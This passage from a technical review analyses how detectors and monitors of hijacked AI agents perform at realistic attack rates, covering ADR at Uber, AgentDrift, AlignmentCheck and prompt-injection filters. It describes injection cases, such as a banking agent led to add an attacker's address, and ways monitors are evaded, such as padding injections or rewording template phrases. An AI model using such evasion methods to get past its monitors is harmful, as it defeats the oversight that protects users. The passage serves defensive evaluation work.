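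The settings for ALRPHFS raise a similar doubt. Xiang and colleagues describe a system that sends any session matching no known pattern to a slower reasoning stage. The version that Li and colleagues tested immediately labels a session benign if its similarity score is 0.5 or less. It would therefore miss an attack unlike anything in its library, and ADR-Bench was designed to contain unusual attacks. ALRPHFS also cost $0.004 per task on AgentDojo but only $0.001 on ADR-Bench, which is consistent with the slower stage running less often.

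### How much of the drop is due to prevalence

The three baselines have much lower precision on ADR-Bench than on AgentDojo. Malicious tasks are rarer there, but the tasks themselves are also different. Reweighting the AgentDojo results to a prevalence of 13.9% separates the two effects. For LlamaFirewall, recall is 37/38 and the FPR is 21/55, which gives

precision = (0.139 × 0.974) / (0.139 × 0.974 + 0.861 × 0.382) ≈ 0.29

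If prevalence were the only difference between the benchmarks, LlamaFirewall would have scored about 0.29 on ADR-Bench. It scored 0.167.

| Detector | Precision on AgentDojo | Reweighted to 13.9% | Measured on ADR-Bench | Likelihood ratio, AgentDojo | Likelihood ratio, ADR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaFirewall | 0.638 | 0.29 | 0.167 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| GuardAgent | 0.771 | 0.44 | 0.231 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
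| ALRPHFS | 0.914 | 0.71 | 0.333 | 15.4 | 3.1 |

The two effects are easier to separate in odds form, where they multiply. The odds that a task is malicious fall from 38:55 in AgentDojo to 42:260 in ADR-Bench, a factor of 4.3 for every detector. The likelihood ratio also falls, by a factor of 2.1 for LlamaFirewall, 2.6 for GuardAgent and 5.0 for ALRPHFS. On a logarithmic scale, prevalence accounts for about two thirds of LlamaFirewall's drop, 60% of GuardAgent's and slightly less than half of ALRPHFS's.

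The rest appears to come mostly from lower recall, which fell from 97% on AgentDojo to 19% on ADR-Bench for LlamaFirewall and from 71% to 21% for GuardAgent. The attacks on ADR-Bench were harder for these detectors, or of a kind they weren't looking for. The false-positive rates mostly don't support blaming hard negatives, even though long business tasks that touch sensitive data can easily look suspicious. LlamaFirewall's rate fell from 38% to 15%, and GuardAgent's fell slightly, from 14.5% to 11.5%.

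ALRPHFS is the only detector whose false-positive rate rose, from 5.5% to 13.1%, while its recall halved. Even this rise is uncertain, because the 5.5% comes from three false alarms in 55 tasks. Its 95% interval is about 2% to 15%, which includes the 13.1% measured on ADR-Bench. The reweighted precision of 0.71 is just as uncertain. With recall held at its measured value, false-positive rates in that interval give a precision between 0.48 and 0.88.

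ADR's AgentDojo rates, by contrast, underestimate its precision on ADR-Bench. They would give a precision of 0.75 when 13.9% of tasks are malicious, but ADR scored 1.000 because it raised no false alarms. Its recall fell from 100% on AgentDojo to 67% on ADR-Bench, a drop that precision doesn't show.

### What zero false alarms in 260 tasks can establish

A detector can have no false alarms in a test and still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is F, the chance of getting through n independent benign tasks without a false alarm is (1 − F)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, address the same problem in small drug trials where no patient suffers a side effect. Their upper limit is the rate at which such a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

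F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 260 tasks this gives about 1.1%, the upper bound on ADR's true FPR on tasks like these, with 95% confidence. At that bound and a recall of 0.667, precision would still be 90% at the benchmark's own prevalence, but it would fall to 37% if one session in a hundred were malicious and to 5.5% if one in a thousand were. To show that at least half of the flags would be right at one in a thousand, Li and colleagues would need about 4,500 benign tasks without a false alarm.

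The usual formula for a confidence interval hides this problem. It adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, which is zero when the observed rate is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for small benchmarks, including the Wilson interval. For an observed share p of n cases, its limits are

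(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For ADR's 28 catches out of 42 attacks, the interval runs from 52% to 79%. The detector might miss half of such attacks, or only a fifth.

Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Bowyer and colleagues show that intervals tend to be too narrow when they ignore clusters of related questions. ADR-Bench probably has such clusters, because GPT-4 wrote benign tasks as variants of existing ones, and a detector that handles one task correctly will tend to handle its variants correctly too. If the 260 benign tasks carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the upper limit on the FPR would rise to 3%, and precision at a prevalence of 1% could be as low as 19%.

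ADR's three false alarms on AgentDojo's 55 benign tasks are another reason not to treat the FPR as zero. If the true rate were the same on both benchmarks, there would be only about a 1 in 200 chance that all three would occur on AgentDojo, so the rate evidently depends on the kind of benign task. ADR's perfect recall on AgentDojo also comes from a small sample. A detector that misses 7% of injections would still catch all 38 about 6% of the time.

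The breakdown by tactic has even smaller samples. ADR caught 13 of the 19 attacks aimed at initial access and execution, five of the nine that manipulate data or the agent's reasoning, all five that bypass security controls, and one of the five that abuse permissions. It also caught all four attacks that disrupt operations, but a detector with a true recall of 47% would catch all four 5% of the time. The figures suggest little beyond a weakness in detecting permission abuse.

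### The test without triage

Li and colleagues also ran the benchmark with triage switched off, so that the second stage examined every task. Recall rose from 0.667 to 0.805, while precision fell from 1.000 to 0.943 with two false alarms. Those numbers don't fit a test with 42 attacks. With two false alarms, a precision of 0.943 means 33 true positives (33/35). But 33 of 42 is a recall of 0.786, and only 33 of 41 gives 0.805, so one malicious task seems to be missing.

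Other tests in the same series have this problem. Recall is 0.585 (24 of 41) without the library of attack techniques and 0.675 (27 of 40) without the policy lookup. One possible explanation is that the researchers left out failed runs. The effect is small but can change a conclusion. Removing the policy lookup appears to raise recall slightly, from 0.667 to 0.675, although the number of attacks caught falls from 28 to 27. If the two absent tasks count as misses, recall falls to 0.643.

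The missing task doesn't change the main finding about triage. When the second stage ran on every task, it caught 33 attacks instead of 28, so triage had probably closed about five attacks as clearly benign. That is a lot for a stage meant to let almost nothing malicious through. Some of the difference could be random variation, since language models don't always give the same answer twice.

The table shows the precision ADR would have under three pairs of error rates. The first pair uses the upper limit of 1.1% for the FPR, and the other two use the observed rates.

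| Error rates | Recall | FPR | Precision at 13.9% | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR-Bench, upper limit for the FPR | 66.7% | 1.1% | 90% | 37% | 5.5% |
| ADR-Bench, without triage | 80.5% | 0.8% | 94% | 51% | 9.5% |
| AgentDojo | 100% | 5.5% | 75% | 16% | 1.8% |

Removing triage also raised the cost from $0.024 to $0.031 per task and the average delay from 18.5 to 28.1 seconds, though ten more seconds hardly matter for a detector that runs hourly. Uber must weigh the five extra attacks caught against two more false alarms in 260 benign tasks, a rate that would add about 77 false alarms a day at 10,000 daily sessions. Li and colleagues chose to deploy the setting with fewer false alarms.

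### Alerts at Uber

The detector had been running at Uber for more than ten months when Li and colleagues wrote their paper. It covered over 7,200 machines and more than 10,000 sessions a day. Analysts reviewed the sessions it flagged and labelled 34% of the alerts true positives, most often because an employee or agent had exposed a credential such as a password or access key. Another 17% were true but not malicious, mainly caused by Uber's own security teams testing the company's defences. The remaining 49% were false positives, largely from long sessions in which an agent analysed a big codebase.

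Precision in use was therefore 34%, or 51% if the security tests count as correct detections, versus 100% on the benchmark. Li and colleagues caution against comparing the two directly because many of the false positives were cautious escalations of complicated sessions that an analyst later found harmless, which differs from contradicting a clean benchmark label. This caution is fair if the queue included sessions that the second stage had only found unclear. But a harmless session takes an analyst time to read whatever the reason for the alert, and precision in deployment is supposed to measure that burden.

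A precision of 34% may be a good result, depending on how rare real incidents are. The paper's data on a simpler filter give a rough idea of that. After finding hundreds of exposed credentials, Uber added a filter that searches prompts for credentials before they leave the machine. In hundreds of thousands of sessions, it correctly detected 206 credentials and raised six false alarms. If each credential came from a different session, at most about 0.1% of sessions contained one. If real incidents of all kinds are about that common, a precision of 34% means that a flag multiplies the odds of an incident by about 500. With a recall of two thirds, the FPR would then be around 0.13%, far below 1.1%, the lowest rate that the benchmark could rule out.

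The guess could easily be several times too high or too low. It uses credentials caught by one tool to estimate the incidents that another tool is designed to detect, and it ignores anything both tools missed. If 1% of sessions contained a real incident, the same 34% would imply an FPR of about 1.3%. If Li and colleagues published the number of alerts along with their percentages, readers could calculate the share of benign sessions that led to an alert almost directly.

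The filter had a precision of 97.2% even though credentials are rare in prompts. It raised six false alarms in at least 200,000 sessions, an FPR of 0.003% or less. This is possible because credentials have recognisable formats that a program can match without understanding the session. Li and colleagues found that such pattern-matching checks fail on attacks where the detector has to work out what a tool does or what the user wanted.

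### Whether 13.9% is realistic

Li and colleagues describe the benchmark's split as "realistic enterprise class imbalance". *ADR* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the slides for their conference talk, also lists the 13.9% malicious share among the enterprise conditions that the benchmark reproduces. This can't be literally true, because 10,000 sessions a day would then include about 1,400 malicious ones, and the 200,000 a day that the slides give for 2026 would include nearly 28,000. By comparison, Uber found hundreds of serious credential exposures in ten months.

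ADR-Bench is best read as resembling a company's traffic in having a benign majority, but not in the size of that majority. The paper calls malicious events in companies "extremely rare", and its section on deployment explains that the benchmark is "not intended to mirror the true incidence rates" of different kinds of incident. With only 302 tasks, it could hardly match the rarity of real attacks. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the benchmark would need 42,000 tasks to include the same 42 attacks.

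For estimating error rates, the number of tasks in each class matters more than the exact share of attacks. ADR-Bench's 260 benign tasks limit ADR's FPR more tightly than AgentDojo's 55 could. Because there are only 42 attacks, ADR's recall is uncertain by more than ten percentage points in either direction. Adding another hundred attacks would raise the prevalence to 35% and make the benchmark look less realistic, but it would also narrow the uncertainty in recall. The low share misleads only readers who take the precision or F1 on ADR-Bench as a forecast for Uber's traffic.

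ADR-Bench's mix of attacks is further from Uber's experience than its benign majority is. The benchmark covers 17 attack techniques, with two or three tasks each on average. In production, leaks of credentials and other data were relatively common, while other kinds of attack were exceedingly rare. Hu and colleagues call prompt injection "surprisingly rare in production" and recommend no action against it for now, but they report that attacks through compromised software packages are increasing. The most frequent true alert at Uber was for a user or agent exposing a credential by accident. None of the 17 techniques is specifically that, although the policy violations may include such cases.

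ADR's recall of 67% is therefore an average over a mix of attacks that Uber doesn't face, and its recall in production could be higher or lower. Alert labels aren't enough to measure production recall, because analysts read only the sessions that ADR flagged. Li and colleagues staged two attacks inside the company, one during an internal hacking exercise and one modelled on AgentFlayer, and ADR detected both.

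## Detectors of hijacked agents scored at attack rates of 1 to 10 percent

ADR-Bench gives each detector's precision at a single attack share. Abbasi and colleagues calculated how well detectors that score the trace of a finished session would do if 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of sessions had been hijacked. Before that, they looked at how other researchers had tested such detectors.

### Eleven evaluations and their attack shares

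Their search covered work up to September 2026 and found eleven evaluations, though it followed no formal protocol and may have missed some. TraceAegis, Praetor, Agent-Sentry and SentinelAgent mostly rely on rules, models of permitted behaviour or a language model's judgement. DriftNet, Trajectory Guard, Skynet, MCPShield and TrajAD are trained models. The other two are LlamaFirewall and AgentDrift, a data set that includes a simple classifier to check its difficulty.

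| Evaluation | Detector | Attacks or anomalies in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Rules and constraints on behaviour | about 50% |
| Praetor | Automaton with checks on tool arguments | Each class scored separately |
| Agent-Sentry | Classifier or rules, allowlist, then a language model | 38.7% and 81.2% |
| AgentDrift | Logistic regression on surface features | 44.2% |
| DriftNet | Transformer that reads embedded steps | 45.0% |
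| Trajectory Guard | Recurrent autoencoder | 45.5% |
| MCPShield | Graph networks and classical models | 49.7%, 68.9% and 86.3% |
| Skynet | Graph encoder trained on benign traces | 16.5% to 59.0% |
| TrajAD | Fine-tuned language model | 50% |
| SentinelAgent | Execution graph and a language model | No quantitative test |
| LlamaFirewall | Input classifier and action monitor | No share for whole traces |

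None of the eleven varied the attack share, and only four reported a measure that covers all thresholds.

Some benchmarks outside the audit have lower attack shares. *StepShield* (2026) tests detectors of agents that go rogue without any injected text, and 8.1% of its test runs are rogue. A language-model judge that catches 95.4% of the rogue runs and flags 5.6% of the benign ones has a precision of 60%, while a pattern matcher that flags 78% of the benign runs has a precision of 8.9%. *StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic base rate, but if 2% of runs were rogue, the judge's precision would be 26%.

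### Synthetic sessions and recorded ones

Most of the results come from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a data set of 12,536 agent sessions that a Llama model wrote. The sessions are 3 to 11 steps long, fall into four categories and cover five domains: email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records.

| Category | What happens | All sessions | Test sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
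| Benign | The agent completes an ordinary task | 4,000 | 600 |
| Hard negative | The agent completes a legitimate task that resembles an attack | 1,500 | 225 |
| Failed attack | The agent reads an injection and refuses it | 1,500 | 225 |
| Attacked | The agent acts on an injection at least once | 5,536 | 831 |

In one attacked session, a bank customer asks about the fees for a $10,000 loan. The fee lookup returns a made-up policy with an instruction to send sensitive information to an outside address, and the agent adds that address as a beneficiary. In one hard negative, the user asks for a summary of an email thread. One email contains a request to forward a document to the company's own audit address, and the agent's summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a vendor. The request and the payment look suspicious, but every recipient is a colleague and every action fits the user's request.

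When Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked the model that wrote the hard negatives to review them, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500, mostly for containing suspicious content. But the researchers then read 1,200 sessions themselves, including 200 hard negatives, and found 99.6% correctly labelled.

The second source is real agent behaviour on simulated tasks. *AgentDojo* (2024) defines 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, and Abbasi and colleagues used recorded runs by five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A run counts as compromised if the attacker's goal was reached. After dropping runs with fewer than two tool calls, they had 2,294 compromised traces and 392 benign ones. They separately scored another 4,987 traces in which the attack failed.

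### The detectors and their thresholds

Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors:

- The behaviour model is a logistic regression on ten features that don't depend on tool names, such as the number of steps, the share of calls that send or change something, and the length of tool outputs.
- The combined model adds a count of how often the agent called each tool.
- The sequence model is a small recurrent network that reads the order of the tool calls along with the ten features.
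- The step-embedding model is their own version of DriftNet. It turns each step's text into a vector and reads the vectors in order.
- The text classifier weighs the words and word pairs in the whole trace, including the injected text.

The sixth detector is AlignmentCheck, the part of LlamaFirewall that audits an agent's actions. According to Meta's documentation, it uses a language model to compare what the agent does with what the user asked for. Abbasi and colleagues ran the released prompt on Llama 3.3 70B and on Claude Sonnet 5.5, without training either model on the benchmarks. They gave the models each tool's name and arguments but not the tool's output or the agent's reasoning, so the models never received the injected text.

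Each trained detector's threshold was the score that flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data, and it stayed fixed during testing. A security team also has to set its threshold before the sessions arrive, without knowing which ones will be hijacked. A researcher who picks the threshold on the test data can hit any recall exactly, which makes the result look more dependable than it is. The sequence model's threshold caught 80% of the training attacks but only 68.2% of the test attacks.

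### What 2 percent does to precision

The main table uses AgentDrift's 831 attacked test sessions and 825 negatives (600 benign sessions and 225 hard negatives). It gives precision and alerts for a 2% attack rate.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | FPR | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
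| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Text classifier | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |

The AlignmentCheck rows use Meta's decision rule, which flags a session if any step looks wrong. Benign AgentDrift sessions average about 5.4 steps, so if errors were independent, Llama's false-positive rate of 22.1% per session would correspond to about 4.5% per step.

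The combined model's row is easy to check. Of 1,000 sessions, 20 are hijacked and 980 are not. The model catches 0.771 × 20 ≈ 15.4 of the hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 0.192 × 980 ≈ 188 of the others, so

precision = 15.4 / (15.4 + 188) ≈ 0.076

That is 12.2 false alerts for each true one. In the test set, where half of the sessions are attacked, the same error rates give a precision of 80%. Precision would be 31% at a 10% attack rate, 3.9% at 1%, and 0.4% at 0.1%.

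An AUROC of 0.879 means that, on average, about 119 of the 980 benign sessions will score higher than a given hijacked one, and an analyst who works down from the highest score has to read those first. For half of its alerts to be correct at a 2% attack rate, the combined model would need an FPR of about 1.6%, a twelfth of its current FPR.

Published detectors also have much lower precision when attacks are rare. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.983 on AgentDrift sessions whose tasks the detector had not seen in training. The detector made 26 errors, of which 12 were missed attacks and 14 were false alarms. None of the false alarms was on a failed attack, so all 14 were among the 729 benign sessions and hard negatives, which gives an FPR of 1.9%. With its recall of 98.5%, DriftNet would have a precision of about 51% at a 2% attack rate and 34% at 1%. That is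 far better than the combined model, but anyone who read only the F1 would expect nearly every alert to be real.

### Which benign sessions, and what to do with failed attacks

The combined model's FPR of 19.2% is an average over two very different groups. It flags 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. If a share h of the benign traffic consists of hard negatives, the overall rate is

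FPR = (1 − h) × 0.118 + h × 0.387

In the test set, h is 27% because of how many sessions of each kind Pinjari and Saint-Germain chose to generate. At a 2% attack rate, precision is 11.7% with no hard negatives and 3.9% when all the negatives are hard. That change lowers precision as much as cutting the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6%.

Nobody knows the value of h in real companies, and it surely varies. A finance department whose agents pay invoices and change account details will produce more sessions that look like attacks than a team whose agents summarise documents. If 5% of benign sessions were hard negatives, the combined model's precision would be about 10.7%. The hard negatives also cover a narrow range of cases. About three quarters mention a sum of $5,000, and about as many mention an audit address at the user's own company, so the FPR measured on them may be a poor guide to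 the FPR on hard negatives in other workplaces.

Sessions in which the agent refused an attack are harder to classify. Abbasi and colleagues train their detectors not to flag these sessions and leave them out of the main table. The combined model still flags 21.8% of them, nearly twice its rate on ordinary sessions. These flags are false alarms for an analyst looking for damage to undo, but they are useful to one who wants to find the poisoned web page before another agent reads it.

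Counting failed attempts as malicious can change precision a good deal. Suppose that 1,000 sessions include 20 successful hijacks and 60 failed attempts, roughly the ratio in the recorded AgentDojo runs. The combined model would flag about 15 of the hijacks, 13 of the failed attempts and 177 of the other sessions. For these same alerts, precision is 7.5% if only successful hijacks count as malicious and 13.9% if failed attempts count too. The wider definition also raises prevalence from 2% to 8% and lowers recall from 77% to 36%.

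Detectors differ in how well they distinguish failed attacks from successful ones. On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck flagged 21.2% of the failed attacks with Llama and 6.3% with Claude. A text classifier trained on AgentDojo flagged 30.8% of them, probably because the injected text is in the trace whether or not the agent followed it.

### Averaging precision over all thresholds

To compare how well detectors rank sessions when attacks are rare, Abbasi and colleagues average precision over all thresholds at a chosen prevalence π:

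weighted average precision = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × precision(θₖ; π)

The thresholds θₖ run from the strictest to the loosest, Rₖ is the recall at θₖ, and R₀ is zero. The usual formula gives the precision at each threshold from the recall and FPR on the full test set. Each threshold's weight is proportional to the number of attacks detected at that threshold but missed at the previous one.

Take a detector with only three thresholds. The strictest catches 40% of attacks with an FPR of 0.5%, the next catches 70% with 5%, and the loosest catches everything with 40%. At a 2% attack rate the three precisions are 0.62, 0.22 and 0.05, and the average is

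0.4 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.33

On a balanced test set it would be 0.89.

The measure comes from Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, who wanted to compare fraud detectors in periods with different amounts of fraud. They express the same correction as a weight on each false positive. If the test set has a prevalence π and the target is π₀, each false positive counts as

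π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

cases. For AgentDrift's test set and a target of 2%, that comes to about 49. The combined model's 158 false positives then weigh as much as 7,800, against 641 true positives, which gives the precision of 7.6% again.

| Detector | AUROC | Weighted average precision at 1% | At 2% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.098 | 0.152 | 0.403 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.156 | 0.232 | 0.523 |
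| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.265 | 0.382 | 0.699 |
| Text classifier | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.856 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.338 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude | 0.817 | 0.038 | 0.072 | 0.287 |

AlignmentCheck with Llama has a higher AUROC than the behaviour model but a much lower weighted average precision, so it must be giving a few benign sessions very high scores. They hardly affect the AUROC, which weights all parts of the ranking equally, but they take up places at the top of the list, where an analyst would start reading.

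### Why discarding attacks widens the interval

In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues discarded most of the attacks to get a test set that actually contained 2% attacks. The interval for the combined model at 2% was then 2.46 times as wide as the one they got by reweighting.

With 825 benign sessions, a 2% attack rate allows only about 17 attacks, so 814 of the 831 must be dropped. Each attack caught or missed then changes recall by about six percentage points, and the standard error of recall is about seven times what it is with all 831. The interval for the final score widened by a smaller factor, 2.46, probably because the benign sessions add their own uncertainty and were the same in both versions. Intervals usually shrink with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting that widening would take about six times as much data.

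Averaging over many random draws doesn't add information either. Siblini and colleagues compared their formula with 1,000 random reductions of a set of credit card payments, and the average score nearly matched the formula's result. Any single draw can score too high or too low, depending on whether it removes the hard cases. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) calls it mostly undesirable to discard the rare class to match a real-world ratio, and suggests adjusting precision by formula instead.

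Reweighting uses all the attacks, but it can't make up for a shortage of benign sessions. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that recall and FPR from a test set are estimates, and that their uncertainty carries over into precision. The sequence model's FPR of 4.5% comes from about 37 false alarms, and the 95% interval for its precision at a 2% attack rate is 18% to 33%. The combined model made more than four times as many false alarms, so its interval is narrower, at 6.7% to 8.8%. A detector with a lower FPR therefore needs a larger benign test set to estimate its precision with the same relative certainty.

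### False alarms when the tools are new

These figures all assume that the FPR will be the same in use as in the test. Abbasi and colleagues tested that assumption by changing the tools. They define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test data whose tool also appears in the training data. Coverage is 100% in AgentDrift's standard split. A company that connects its agents to a new payment service or ticket system would have lower coverage.

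In one experiment, the names of randomly chosen tools were hidden in the test sessions and nothing else was changed. Once no known tool names remained, the combined model's false positive rate had risen from 19.2% to 65.7%, and the sequence model's from 4.5% to 73.7%. At a 2% attack rate, a false positive rate of 65.7% limits precision to 3.0% even if the detector catches every attack, compared with 2% from flagging every session. The two models' AUROCs fell to 0.787 and 0.674. The behaviour model, the simplest of the three, ignores tool names, and its AUROC stayed at 0.830, which was now the highest. The combined model had already lost its lead when about half of the tool calls were unfamiliar.

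This happens because the combined model counts calls to the tools it knows, so when a session uses only unknown tools, every count is zero. Few training sessions looked like that, and the model's weights happen to turn the zero counts into evidence of an attack. When Abbasi and colleagues held out a whole domain with all its tools, the zero counts multiplied the model's estimated odds of an attack by 5 to 7, for both benign and hijacked sessions. The sequence model has a special symbol for an unknown tool, but the symbol never occurs in training, so the network never learns how to process it.

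Hiding a random 20% of the tool names during training largely fixes the false alarms. The sequence model's false positive rate then stays between 5.3% and 7.0% at every level of coverage, and the model does no worse on familiar tools.

The step-embedding model reads a tool's name as ordinary text, so a new name still gives it some information, but this doesn't help with every change. On AgentDrift's standard split, the model's FPR was 0.1%, and its precision at a 2% attack rate would be above 90%. When a whole domain was held out, its FPR was 4.6% for medical sessions, 4.9% for coding and 10.6% for web browsing, so its precision at the same attack rate could be at most 31% in any of the three. In the other two domains its recall dropped instead, to 34.5% for banking and 62.0% for email.

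An operator who notices a jump in alerts can raise the threshold until alerts return to their old level, which takes no labels. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain. The combined model's FPR fell to between 22% and 31% on average. But a higher threshold can't restore the ranking of sessions, and the sequence model's recall fell to between 12% and 27% when they assumed that 2% of the sessions were hijacked.

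In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, which describes MCPShield, Zavrak (2026) found that random splits can inflate AUROC by up to 26 percentage points compared with splits in which no task appears in both the training and test data. Liu found that ProtectAI v2, a filter for incoming text, flags 0.5% of web pages but 30.1% of the benign tool outputs in AgentDojo. On AgentDrift, new tasks alone made no clear difference to AUROC, probably because all tasks within a domain share the same tools.

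### AlignmentCheck on two benchmarks

The five detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The combined model flagged 22.4% of the benign traces and 22.5% of the compromised ones, so its alerts did not help distinguish the two. The benchmark can be learned, since the same kinds of detector reached AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained them on other AgentDojo tasks.

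AlignmentCheck, trained on neither benchmark, did far better. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. Its precision at a 2% attack rate was another matter:

| Model behind AlignmentCheck | Benchmark | Recall | FPR | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
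| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Recall barely differs between the rows, so nearly all of the sixfold range in precision comes from the false positive rate. Neither model is better on both benchmarks. Someone who tested only on AgentDojo would pick Claude and expect about two false alerts for each true one. On AgentDrift, the same program would raise more than 17 false alerts for each true one.

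The best figure is also the least certain, because an FPR of 3.8% means only about 15 of 392 benign traces were flagged, and the interval for precision runs from 20% to 59%. Claude refused to answer 174 times on the AgentDojo traces, and the released software treats an unreadable answer as a flag, so some of the flags weren't judgements. Leaving the refusals out lowers the FPR to 2.8%, which would raise precision to about 39% if recall stayed the same. Before running the monitor, Abbasi and colleagues registered a prediction that the upper end of the precision interval would stay below 50% on both benchmarks. The prediction held for Llama but failed for Claude.

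Meta's own figures are better. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a news article on the release, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks in a private data set with an FPR of 2.5%, which would give a precision of about 40% at a 2% attack rate. Meta used a different model, Llama 4 Maverick, and let it read the agent's reasoning. Chennabasappa and colleagues call this part of LlamaFirewall "still experimental", so the low precision measured later doesn't contradict their claims, but it shows that a team can't expect Meta's 2.5% FPR with its own model and sessions.

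### Why the text classifier is not a counterexample

In the main table, the text classifier catches 76.3% of attacks and flags none of the 825 negatives, which gives it 100% precision at any attack rate. This seems to refute the whole argument, but the result has two problems, and the small sample is the lesser one. Zero flags in 825 sessions still allow an FPR of about 0.4%, so precision could be as low as 77% at a 2% attack rate and about 16% at 0.1%.

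The classifier has mostly learned how Pinjari and Saint-Germain made the data. They used a separate set of instructions for each category, and each set left traces in the wording. The word most strongly associated with harmless sessions is "2026", which has nothing to do with whether an agent has been hijacked. It occurs in 74% of benign training sessions and 85% of failed attacks, but in only 5% of attacked sessions and none of the hard negatives. Removing all digits, or the names of people and companies, changes the AUROC by no more than 0.001, because so many other words also indicate the category.

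Pinjari and Saint-Germain found similar leaks themselves. One invented web domain, ext-audit.com, appears in 29% of the injected tool outputs. Because of how they ran the generation jobs, most of the fictional users in four of the five domains also appear in only one kind of session. A program can correctly predict whether a session is attacked about 86% of the time, without reading anything the agent did, by looking up the user's details in the training data and choosing the kind of session that user usually appears in.

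On AgentDojo, the text classifier's AUROC falls to 0.520 and it flags no traces. Training it on AgentDojo raises its AUROC to 0.996, but it can then use another shortcut. Five fixed phrases from the benchmark's attack templates occur in 99.6% of compromised traces, 94.7% of failed attacks and no benign traces. An attacker who worded the injection differently would avoid all five.

So the classifier's 100% precision is correct for sessions written by the same model from the same instructions, but nobody has to defend sessions like that. The step-embedding model has an AUROC of 0.998 on AgentDrift and 0.481 on AgentDojo, so its high precision is also suspect. DriftNet's may be too, since it was trained and tested on this data.

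### Seven recommendations

Abbasi and colleagues turn their results into a checklist for anyone who tests a detector of this kind:

1. Report AUROC together with weighted average precision and the precision at a fixed threshold, for stated attack rates such as 1% to 10%, with intervals based on the full test set.
2. Say which kinds of negatives lie behind each precision figure, and give the FPR for each kind and the recall for each pattern of attack.
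3. Report tool coverage for every split, and include a split in which many tools are new.
4. Fix thresholds without test data and show how they behave on each test set. If new tools are likely, hide some tool names during training.
5. Include a simple text classifier to show how much the wording alone gives away, and alter any cue that an attacker controls.
6. When a detector fails on a second benchmark, train one on that benchmark to see whether the task can be learned there, and say how failed attacks are labelled.
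7. Test released monitors in the same way, using their own decision rule at a stated attack rate.

The first item takes almost no work, since anyone who has recall and FPR can do the calculation. The second also takes little work and, judging by these results, matters about as much. The range of 1% to 10% needs some care because its lower end reflects the size of the test sets, and nobody measured it in real traffic.

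### How far the results reach

AgentDrift is synthetic and comes from one model. Its domains share no tools, so a held-out domain is a harder test than most companies would face. The AgentDojo traces are more natural, but only 392 are benign, so even a detector that flagged none of them could have an FPR of 0.76%. The rule that dropped short runs removed 236 benign runs, more than a third of the total, and one model, GPT-4o, produced 81% of the compromised traces. The two benchmarks differ in so many ways that the failure to transfer can't be traced to a single cause. The published detectors in the audit might do better than the simple ones tested here.

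No attacker in the study tried to evade detection, and among the eleven audited evaluations, only Praetor's included one who did. The detectors had learned that attacked sessions in AgentDrift tend to have short tool outputs, but the attacker writes part of that output and can make it longer. In a small experiment, Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to each injection. Recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the combined model, from 68.2% to zero for the sequence model, and from 79.6% to 53.1% for the step-embedding model. They did not check whether an agent would still obey the padded injections. If it would, the combined model's precision at a 2% attack rate would drop from 7.6% to about 0.3%, below the 2% expected from picking sessions at random.

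## Prompt-injection filters tested at low false-positive rates

Unlike a trace detector, a prompt-injection filter checks each prompt or tool output before it reaches the model, and a flag usually blocks the text or stops the task. Nearly all of this text is harmless, so filter designers tend to set a false-positive rate, often 1%, and then compare filters by their recall at that rate.

To calculate recall at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR), a researcher sets the threshold so that only 1% of benign inputs score above it, then measures the share of attacks that score above it. At that FPR, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100 even with perfect recall, so precision is at most about 50% when one input in a hundred is an attack and about 9% when one in a thousand is.

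The choice of 1% seems to be based on what users will tolerate. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial filter, reports that, according to operators, users start to ignore or bypass a detector when its false-positive rate exceeds about 1%.

### PromptShield and the case for a low cap

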